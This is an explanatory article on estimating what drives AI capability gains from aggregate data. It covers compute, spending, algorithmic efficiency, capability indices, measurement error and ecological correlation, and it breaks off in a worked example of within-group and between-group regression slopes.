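# Inferring what drives AI capability progress from aggregate data on compute and spending

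## The causal question and the inputs involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since about 2010. Over the same years, their developers have spent more money, hired more researchers, bought more computing power and found better training methods. Research on the causes of AI progress tries to estimate how much each of these inputs contributed. Some researchers run experiments in which they train two models that differ in a single respect. Others use aggregate data, which gives a capability score and some measure of the inputs for each of many AI models, companies, countries or years.

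The basic difficulty with aggregate data is that everything has grown at once. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given date) has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The dashboard also shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising 2.5-fold a year. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, headcount has doubled each year at OpenAI, and has grown 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. Meanwhile, the best score on Epoch's capability index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Capability therefore correlates with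 each of these inputs, but it correlates just as well with the calendar year, which has no effect on models, so the correlations alone can't show which inputs drive progress.

Cases where the series do not move together are valuable but rare. For example, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although it had historically used around 100 times more compute with each whole-numbered generation of GPT.

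### Three meanings of "driver"

The Epoch dashboard describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". That could mean that scale predicts capability well, that some method of accounting attributes most of the past gain to scale, or that capability would have risen much less if developers had not scaled up. To help distinguish these claims, suppose that after 2023 no developer had trained a model with more compute than that year's largest runs. Frontier training compute would have stayed around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points.

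An analyst can predict capability without knowing what causes it. A model's training compute is a good predictor of its score, so an analyst can use it to estimate the strength of a model that nobody outside the company has tested. In most years, OpenAI's headcount would also have been a fair predictor of how strong OpenAI's best model was. But neither correlation shows what effect the 2023 ceiling would have had.

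The accounting question is how to divide up a gain that has already happened. Analysts usually start from effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor describes how much further a given amount of compute goes than it did in a base year. It grows through algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, whether through better methods or better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures algorithmic progress as the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while efficiency grew about 80-fold, based on a threefold improvement a year for four years.

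These factors multiply, so their shares are calculated with logarithms. The 10,000-fold growth in compute is four tenfold steps, and the 80-fold growth in efficiency is about 1.9, so compute's share is 4 out of 5.9, or 68%. But the threefold annual rate for efficiency is very uncertain. In a newsletter essay on software progress, Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year for recent models, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, efficiency also grows by four steps in four years, and compute's share drops to half. Published estimates of the share vary partly because of uncertainties like this one.

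The intervention question is how capable AI would be today under the 2023 ceiling. The accounting attributes 68% of the gain to compute, but the ceiling would have removed 68% of later progress only if efficiency had kept improving at the same pace without larger runs. Some evidence suggests it would not have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured in logarithms, to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If later improvements behaved the same way, a ceiling on runs would have held back efficiency as well. The 88% figure relies on small training runs and an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, so it suggests that efficiency may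 depend on larger runs but does not reliably measure how much.

Nobody has observed a world in which the ceiling was in force. The Epoch essay gives a smaller example of the same problem. Records of existing models do not show what GPT-4 would have been like with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

### The inputs, and the money behind them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs to frontier progress. A causal analysis needs a slightly longer list that separates the different uses of compute and includes the people who invent the algorithms.

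Training compute, in the strict sense, covers only the run that produces a released model. Experiment compute, the larger of the two, covers research, including trial runs at various sizes, tests of new ideas, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. These are shares of dollars spent, and research tends to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the split in FLOP is probably less lopsided. Even so, the imagined ceiling would have applied directly to only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

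Developers also need compute to serve users, which brings in revenue. Using more compute at this stage can also raise capability directly, because a system that computes for longer before answering often answers better. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went on serving customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic runs all of this on one shared pool of chips and does not disclose how it decides the split.

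Both the amount and the quality of data matter. Researchers choose the experiments and turn the results into new methods. AI systems now do part of that work, though how much they had sped up Anthropic was disputed in 2026. Algorithms come mostly from researchers' work combined with the compute used for experiments. A developer behind the frontier can also get them cheaply by reading rivals' papers or training on the output of rivals' models.

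Money buys nearly all of these inputs. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for serving users, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. According to Epoch's essay on software progress, OpenAI and Anthropic also each spend billions on data. Because spending pays for the other inputs, it makes little sense to list it as a separate one.

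An analyst who enters spending and training compute as two separate causes comes close to entering one cause twice, because most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. If training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, training compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49). That is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI observes, though the match is rough because the price figure starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of that growth. Epoch AI also attributes most of the longer-term growth in training compute, which has averaged 4.4-fold a year since 2010, to higher spending.

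### Slope, explained variation and confounding

Most work on aggregate data uses regression, which fits a line through data points. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is a good small example. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The paper uses two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but share training methods. The paper fits a straight line to the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute.

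The slope of such a line is the rise in capability for each step along the compute axis. Their slope was about 0.454, so ten times more compute multiplies the time horizon by 10 to the power 0.454, or about 2.8. R² is the fraction of the differences in capability that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With one shared slope, R² was 0.949 when compute was adjusted for how well each developer had balanced model size against data, and 0.906 without that adjustment.

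A high R² shows that the points lie near the line, but not why. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates over the same years will give an R² near 1, so OpenAI's headcount appears to explain progress in its models very well.

Often the problem is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the input and the capability. For example, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that a strong founding team, a well-placed product and luck brought OpenAI and Anthropic early success, which then attracted investment, customers and talented staff. A team that writes better training code and also raises more money for chips will have both more compute and better models, so a regression across companies will attribute some of the effect of the team's skill to compute. The essay also says that xAI built two gigantic data centres in record time, failed to produce a leading model, and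 handed one of the centres to Anthropic. This is one observer's judgement of one company, but it fits the suspicion that part of the apparent effect of compute comes from the people who use it.

Whitfill and colleagues largely avoid this confounder by comparing models within the same family, where the team and the methods stay the same. But they study only two families of openly available models, which may not behave like frontier models, and they do not regard the evidence as decisive.

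### Direct and total effects

Even without confounding, a slope is only part of the answer to the intervention question, because changing one input can change the others. The direct effect of training compute is its effect when every other input stays the same. The total effect also includes the effects of any resulting changes in experiments, staff, data and algorithms. Training a bigger model with last year's methods shows the direct effect. If that model also earns revenue that pays for more experiments, the gains from the better methods those experiments produce are part of the total effect.

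The same paper contains a simple theory that makes the distinction concrete. In it,

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where growth means the yearly rise in the logarithm. Efficiency, in turn, depends on experiment compute. With an estimate for OpenAI that the paper borrows, efficiency eventually grows 0.95 times as fast as experiment compute does. Say that both kinds of compute have been growing at the same rate, and then freeze training compute alone. The first term in the bracket disappears and the second stays, so time horizons keep growing at 0.95/1.95, or 49%, of the old pace. That is the direct effect. If the freeze also stops the growth of experiment compute, say because investors lose interest in companies that cannot build bigger models, then efficiency gains dwindle as well and growth fades towards zero.

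Including researchers as an input weakens the result. In a variant in the paper's appendix, researchers have about two-thirds of the weight in producing better algorithms, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If compute was growing fivefold a year before the freeze, a third of the old pace remains when only training runs are frozen, and about an eighth when all research compute is.

So the same imagined policy could leave progress at anywhere from half its old pace to zero, depending on how the policy affects experiments and whether researchers count as an input. The total effect could also be smaller than the direct one if companies moved the money they saved on large runs into research. Whitfill and colleagues assume the link from experiment compute to algorithms. They call this assumption contestable and point out that it rules out by construction a world in which AI researchers speed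 up progress without more compute.

### Who needs the answer

Forecasters need an answer to the causal question because compute may not keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI has argued that scaling will slow soon, since larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before they commit hundreds of billions of dollars. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of time horizons, or cuts it by about 45% if researchers are included. Using OpenAI's spending projections as of 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. A forecaster who believed that algorithms advance regardless of compute would expect much shorter delays from the same projections.

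Forecasters need a total effect, since a shortage of money would reduce both experiments and final runs. A government that limits the size of training runs is making a different intervention, close to the 2023 ceiling, and needs to know how fast efficiency improves under the limit. After three years, a run of fixed size can do what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 1,000 times as much if it improves tenfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of hardware, or start with a large amount, because developers need less and less of it to reach a given capability.

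The effect of a temporary limit also depends on what happens after it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a leading developer that stops making larger runs and later resumes. Its capabilities may jump to where they would have been without the pause, in which case the delay disappears soon after the limit ends. Or they may start growing again at the old rate from where they stopped, which would make the delay permanent. The essay predicts an outcome somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where.

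## Measuring capability, compute and spending

A dataset on AI progress typically has a row for each model or company and columns for capability, compute and spending. Analysts estimate capability from test scores, compute from a formula or from records of chips and electricity, and spending from company accounts and press reports. Errors in these estimates can change which input appears to drive progress.

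### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. The simplest measure of capability is a model's percentage score on one benchmark, but this rarely works for long. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to 100% that the benchmark can't tell them apart. Hard benchmarks also can't tell early models apart, because they all score near zero. GPT-2 was much more capable than GPT-1, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems.

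*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35.

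A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. If one model has been tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the same medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the two models. The original paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because a score near either end of the scale gives little information about how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

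The fit that produces the capability index uses neither release dates nor training compute. This matters for causal work because, if compute had helped determine a model's index score, a regression of the score on compute would partly reproduce the analyst's own assumption.

Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of the models. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving every slope. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. The original paper gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

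These choices change the slope of a regression on compute, but they don't affect its R² or the share of progress it attributes to compute. The choice of an S-shaped curve matters more. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This holds only if the curve has the right shape. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so progress could appear to speed up or slow down in different years.

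Index scores also have error. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so that interval spans more than four months of progress. Scores can also shift when Epoch adds new results, even for models whose own results haven't changed, so two studies that download the index in different months will use slightly different data.

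### One benchmark or many

Suppose an analyst measures capability by raw ARC-AGI scores. With the slope and difficulty given above, a model at 145.4 on the index scores 50%. Another ten index points raise the score by 39 percentage points, the next ten by 9, and the ten after that by 1. From a regression on raw scores, the analyst would conclude that the returns to compute had collapsed, even though the models had improved by the same amount each time.

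Analysts can partly correct for this with a logit transformation, which replaces a score y with ln(y / (1 − y)) to straighten the S-curve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. But the transformation magnifies noise near the ceiling. Going from 98% to 99% counts about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%, so a few faulty questions can noticeably change how the best models compare.

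*A Rosetta Stone* tested whether its combined index predicts METR's time horizons better than individual benchmarks do. The index had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks that shared enough models with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few points. The index is therefore usually the better choice for long-run comparisons, though it inherits many of the weaknesses of its component benchmarks.

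Developers can tune a model to a popular benchmark by choosing training data that resembles it, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. They can also publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits this selective reporting by running some evaluations itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards, but developers can still tune their models to the benchmarks.

Developers also have different priorities. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse. These differences aren't visible in a single index number, and relying on one benchmark can exaggerate them. Mertens and colleagues measured how efficiently models turned compute into benchmark scores, adjusting for developer and release period. The model at the 90th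 percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficient on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems.

Random errors in the capability column make a regression less precise but do not bias its slope. Tuning is more harmful because it may not be random. If the companies with the most compute also tune their models the most, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the effect of tuning. If tuning has become more common everywhere, the estimated effect of the calendar year will include it instead.

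### Counting training compute

For a language model, analysts usually estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to make a prediction, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter, for a total of about 6. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

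Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the parameter count in the rule should include only those. For a model that uses 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters per token, counting all of them would overstate compute 15-fold.

Even with the right parameter count, the rule covers only the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good answers. These attempts use compute but don't appear in the count of training tokens. The rule also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to train a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. *A Rosetta Stone* excludes models trained on a teacher's outputs from its estimate of algorithmic progress, because leaving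 out the teacher's compute could make a small model appear to have reached a high score with very little compute.

Reasoning at run time causes a different mismatch, because it can raise a model's capability score without adding to its training compute. According to Epoch AI, the frontier's current pace began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, and models without this kind of reasoning have improved by only 6 index points a year. Extra reinforcement learning and run-time compute may explain much of this difference in pace, but an analyst who relies on the rule measures neither. Some of the difference could also come from developers putting their best work into reasoning models.

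The most serious problem with measuring recent frontier models is missing data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish parameter and token counts for their leading models. Outsiders have to estimate compute from indirect evidence or leave the value blank, and even the estimates for GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the Mertens dataset, are disputed. *A Rosetta Stone* had enough data on just twelve models to measure how capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. All twelve were from Meta's Llama families, and none was newer than Llama 3.1.

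Filling in missing compute values can also make it harder to identify what drives progress. If an analyst gives each model with undisclosed compute the value that the historical trend predicts for its release date, the compute data partly duplicates the release dates. A regression then can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of time.

A company's total compute is sometimes easier to estimate than the compute used in one training run. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's data-centre power and the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. It found that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more work per watt. Estimates are less certain for companies that share their chips with other businesses. Epoch AI puts Google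 DeepMind's compute in late 2025 at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The range is wide because it isn't clear how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, cloud customers and other products.

### From dollars to training compute

Spending data are often easier to find than compute data. To convert one into the other, an analyst needs three more numbers:

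training FLOP = compute spending × FLOP per dollar × share used for training × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a company spends $1 billion renting chips that cost $2 an hour and can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Each dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at full speed, so the budget buys 1.8 × 10²⁷. If a tenth of the chip time goes to the final training run, and utilisation is 40%, the run uses 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the share is actually a fifth, the run uses twice as much.

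The factors multiply, so training compute and spending grow at different rates if any of the other three factors changes. If spending triples and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, training compute should grow 4.5-fold. But if the company also halves the share that goes to final runs, training compute should grow only 2.25-fold.

The spending figures have become more reliable since Anthropic filed to go public. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of almost $40 billion a year.

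Growth in between was uneven, so "fourfold a year" is only an average. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. That implies about $2.4 billion in 2024 and more than fivefold growth from 2023 to 2024. The company spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 2.4 times the 2025 pace, and it spent more in the third quarter than in the previous two quarters combined. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

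The filing also lets us check Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 expenses, which was based on press reports. The estimate was only about 7% too low for compute, but it put all other expenses at $2.9 billion, while the filing implies $5.3 billion. Part of the gap may come from differences in what each total includes, but staff and other costs were evidently much harder to estimate from outside than compute.

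Capital spending by the large cloud companies is a weaker substitute for developers' own figures. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put it at nearly $700 billion for 2026, but some of that money pays for data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, and for maintaining existing systems. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers make up only 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. There is also a delay between investment and use. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so it will often be a mistake to match a year's investment to that year's models.

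### How the spending divides

The chain also needs the share of compute that goes to training, which developers rarely disclose. Even Anthropic's filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments. A rough split is possible by borrowing the lowest and highest shares of R&D compute spending that Denain and Wu estimated for final runs at other developers, 9.6% and 22.6%. Applying these shares to Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 gives the following:

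| Use of compute | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 2.4 | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (upper estimate) | 0.6 | 7% |
| Final training runs (borrowed shares) | 0.6–1.3 | 6–15% |
| Experiments, other research and internal use | 4.6–5.4 | 51–60% |

The split between the last two rows is very uncertain because it assumes that Anthropic in 2026 resembled a different company in an earlier period. But even at the top of the range, final training runs would be a small part of total compute spending, so that total is a poor guide to the compute used to train any one model.

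The shares also change over time. According to figures Tom's Hardware took from the filing, Anthropic's total compute spending grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold, while spending on training, research and internal use grew 4.9-fold. An analyst who used the total would have understated growth in research compute and overstated growth in serving.

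Research compute is also becoming harder to separate from serving compute. Researchers now use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and running those agents takes the same kind of compute as answering a customer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month as of October 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and running models for research as one of the biggest unknowns in its field.

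### The lack of an obvious deflator

Economists usually compare spending across years by dividing it by a price index, or deflator, so that the result reflects how much the money bought. AI developers mainly buy computation and skilled labour. The price of computation is falling, while competition for researchers tends to push wages up, so no single index suits both.

Suppose a developer doubles its spending in a year, while a dollar comes to buy 1.49 times as much chip performance and wages rise 20%. Its spending has grown 2.98-fold when deflated by the price of computation and 1.67-fold when deflated by wages. Compute made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. If wages made up the rest, weighting the two figures by these shares would give 2.43-fold growth. But the combined figure assumes that researchers and chips are interchangeable in proportion to their cost, and how interchangeable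 they are is part of what the regression is meant to estimate.

Computation doesn't have a single price either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says that when customer demand exceeded its supply, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts. A sudden rise in spending can therefore overstate the rise in compute. Developers that rent chips on long contracts keep older ones in use for years, so the average cost of their computation may fall more slowly than the price of new chips.

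The quantity of compute is hard to define. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agent's speed also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. FLOP per dollar is a reasonable deflator for training spending, but it would have missed much of the improvement in serving.

### What measurement error does to a regression

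Errors in an input are worse than errors in the capability score, because even random ones bias the result. Say that an analyst regresses capability on the logarithm of compute, and that each compute figure contains a random error unrelated to anything else. With enough data, the estimated slope approaches

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true log compute across the models and E is the variance of the error. The fraction V / (V + E) is at most 1, so the slope shrinks towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation. It happens because some models appear to have high compute only through error, and those models are no more capable than their true compute would predict.

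Random errors in compute estimates multiply the estimated slope of capability on log compute by the fraction V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true log compute and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose ten times more compute truly adds 10 index points, and the typical error is a factor of two, or 0.3 on a base-10 log scale. In a varied set of models whose log compute has a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is 1 / 1.09, and the estimated slope is 9.2. Among frontier models whose compute differs by only about a factor of two, V is about as small as E, and the slope drops to about 5 even with more data of the same quality.

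Adding the calendar year to the regression makes attenuation worse. Compute rises steadily over time, so once the regression accounts for the year, it can learn about the effect of compute only from models that have more or less of it than is usual for their date. V then becomes the variance around the time trend, which is much smaller than the total variance. The year has no measurement error and moves with true compute, so it picks up the credit that compute loses:

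estimated yearly effect = true yearly effect + (1 − r) × true compute slope × yearly growth of log compute

where r is V / (V + E) with the smaller V. Imagine that compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 on the log scale, and that better methods add 7 points a year on their own. With a compute slope of 10, compute also adds 7 points a year, so the frontier rises by 14 and each source deserves half the credit. The table shows what the regression would find if models typically differed from the time trend by a factor of two.

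| Quality of the compute data | Points per tenfold compute | Points per year credited to the calendar | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 7 | 50% |
| Random errors of about a factor of two | 5 | 10.5 | 25% |
| No random errors, but measured growth is threefold instead of fivefold | 10 | 9.2 | 34% |

The last row represents a systematic error, which could arise if analysts count only the main stage of training while developers put a growing amount of compute into reinforcement learning and synthetic data. In all three cases the regression reproduces the 14-point annual rise, so the shares can be wrong even when the regression fits the overall trend well. Many studies interpret the calendar effect as algorithmic progress, so poor compute data can make algorithms look more important than they are.

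If the analyst knows the size of the random errors, dividing the estimated slope by r corrects it. Here, dividing 5 by 0.5 recovers the true slope of 10. The analyst can find r using a second set of compute estimates, such as one based on electricity use instead of parameters and tokens. If the two sets have independent errors of similar size, the correlation between them, after removing the time trend, equals r. But if both rely on the same leaked figure or the same guess about utilisation, the correlation will be higher than r and the correction will be too small.

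## Choosing the unit of comparison: ecological correlation

The unit of observation in a dataset on AI progress is whatever each row describes, such as a training run, model, developer, country or year. An analyst with scores for many models may average them by company, because spending figures usually come by company, or by year, because that makes trends easier to see. But averaging the same scores over different groups can triple the estimated effect of compute, or turn it from positive to negative.

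### Robinson's census correlations

In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated the problem in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using 1930 US census data on the race, birthplace and literacy of 97 million people aged ten or over. He first correlated these traits across individuals. He then calculated ecological correlations, in which each unit is a group of people. He compared the percentage of each area's population that was Black, or foreign-born, with the percentage that was illiterate, first across states and then across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions of the country.

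| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together along a straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Race therefore predicted a region's literacy rate almost perfectly but an individual's literacy only weakly.

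For birthplace, even the sign changes. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was unusually literate. Someone who had only the state averages might have concluded that immigrants read better than their neighbours. This mistake, inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups, is the ecological fallacy. (A correction in 2011 found that Robinson had used the wrong state data for birthplace. The right correlation is −0.46, which is still negative.)

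State percentages show what share of each state's people were immigrants and what share were illiterate, but not how many people were both. Robinson pointed out that the same percentages are compatible with many different individual correlations. Similarly, a company's average compute and average score don't show whether its larger models scored higher.

### Why averaging changes a correlation

One person's literacy depends on family, age, schooling and much else, so race alone predicts it poorly. Averaging over a region of millions of people cancels out most of these personal differences, but not regional ones such as the quality of the schools. The correlation between averages can therefore be close to 1 even when the relationship among individuals is weak. It can also have the opposite sign if the regional differences work against the individual relationship.

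Robinson expressed this as an equation, which can be rearranged as

r = η_x η_y r_B + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) r_W

Here r is the correlation among individuals, r_B is the ecological correlation weighted by group size, and r_W is the typical correlation inside the groups. The η terms measure clustering, where η_x² is the fraction of the variation in x that lies between groups and η_y² is the same fraction for y. If both η terms are 0.3, an ecological correlation of 0.9 adds only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.08, to r.

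The equation also helps explain why the correlations in the table are stronger for divisions than for states. Merging states into divisions makes each area more mixed. This raises the correlation inside areas, which by itself would lower the ecological correlation, but it also weakens the clustering, which raises the ecological correlation. Robinson found that the second effect is much more important.

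*Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county averages to explain infant deaths, includes an invented dataset that shows how far the correlation between group averages can differ from the correlation among individuals. The dataset has 16 individuals in four groups. The correlation is 0.998 between the group averages but −0.072 among the individuals. Recalculating from the individual values gives a correlation of about −0.94 within the groups, which almost cancels out the positive relationship between groups when all the individuals are pooled.

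### Redrawing the groups

Geographers use the term "modifiable areal unit problem" for the wider issue that results depend on how the analyst divides up the map. Results can change with the size of the areas, as they did for Robinson, or with the boundaries, even when the size stays about the same. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, gives the example of the United States, which the Census Bureau splits into nine divisions and the Environmental Protection Agency into ten regions. Even a simple average can change with the units used. The population of Washington, D.C. was 69% non-white, but the average was 72% over census tracts and 56% over zip codes.

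In the 1970s the geographer Stan Openshaw tested how much boundaries affect a correlation by changing only the boundaries. According to GIScience Research (2026), which set out to reproduce his experiment, he started with the 99 counties of Iowa and found a correlation of 0.35 between the share of residents over 65 and the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote. He then combined the counties into a few larger zones in thousands of different ways, and the correlation depended heavily on the zones. Geographers have found no way to predict how a given change of boundaries will affect the relationship between two variables (Lee, Rogers and Soifer 2025, *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*).

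AI data have boundaries like these too. An analyst could treat Meta's Llama, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Code Llama as four model families or as the work of one developer. Google merged its two main AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, so the labs' earlier models could be counted under one organisation or two. Either grouping is reasonable in both cases, but the choice can change the result.

### Within and between slopes

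A small invented example shows the effect on a regression. Three developers have each trained three models. Compute is on a base-10 log scale, so an increase of one unit means ten times as much compute.

| Developer | Log compute of its models | Scores | Average log compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 24, 25 | 35, 40, 45 | 24 | 40 |
| B | 24, 25, 26 | 50, 55, 60 | 25 | 55 |
| C | 25, 26, 27 | 65, 70, 75 | 26 | 70 |

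Within each company, ten times as much compute is associated with 5 more points (the within slope). Across company averages, the same increase is associated with 15 more points (the between slope). A regression on all nine models that ignores which company made them gives a pooled slope of 10.

The three slopes are related by an exact identity:

pooled slope = w × between slope + (1 − w) × within slope

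The weight w is the fraction of the variation in log compute that lies between companies, where variation is the sum of squared distances from the average. For the nine models, that sum is 12. Replacing each model's log compute with its developer's average reduces it to 6, so w is one half and the pooled slope is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10. The identity holds because a regression slope is the joint variation of the two quantities divided by the variation in the input, and both split exactly into between-group and within-group parts.

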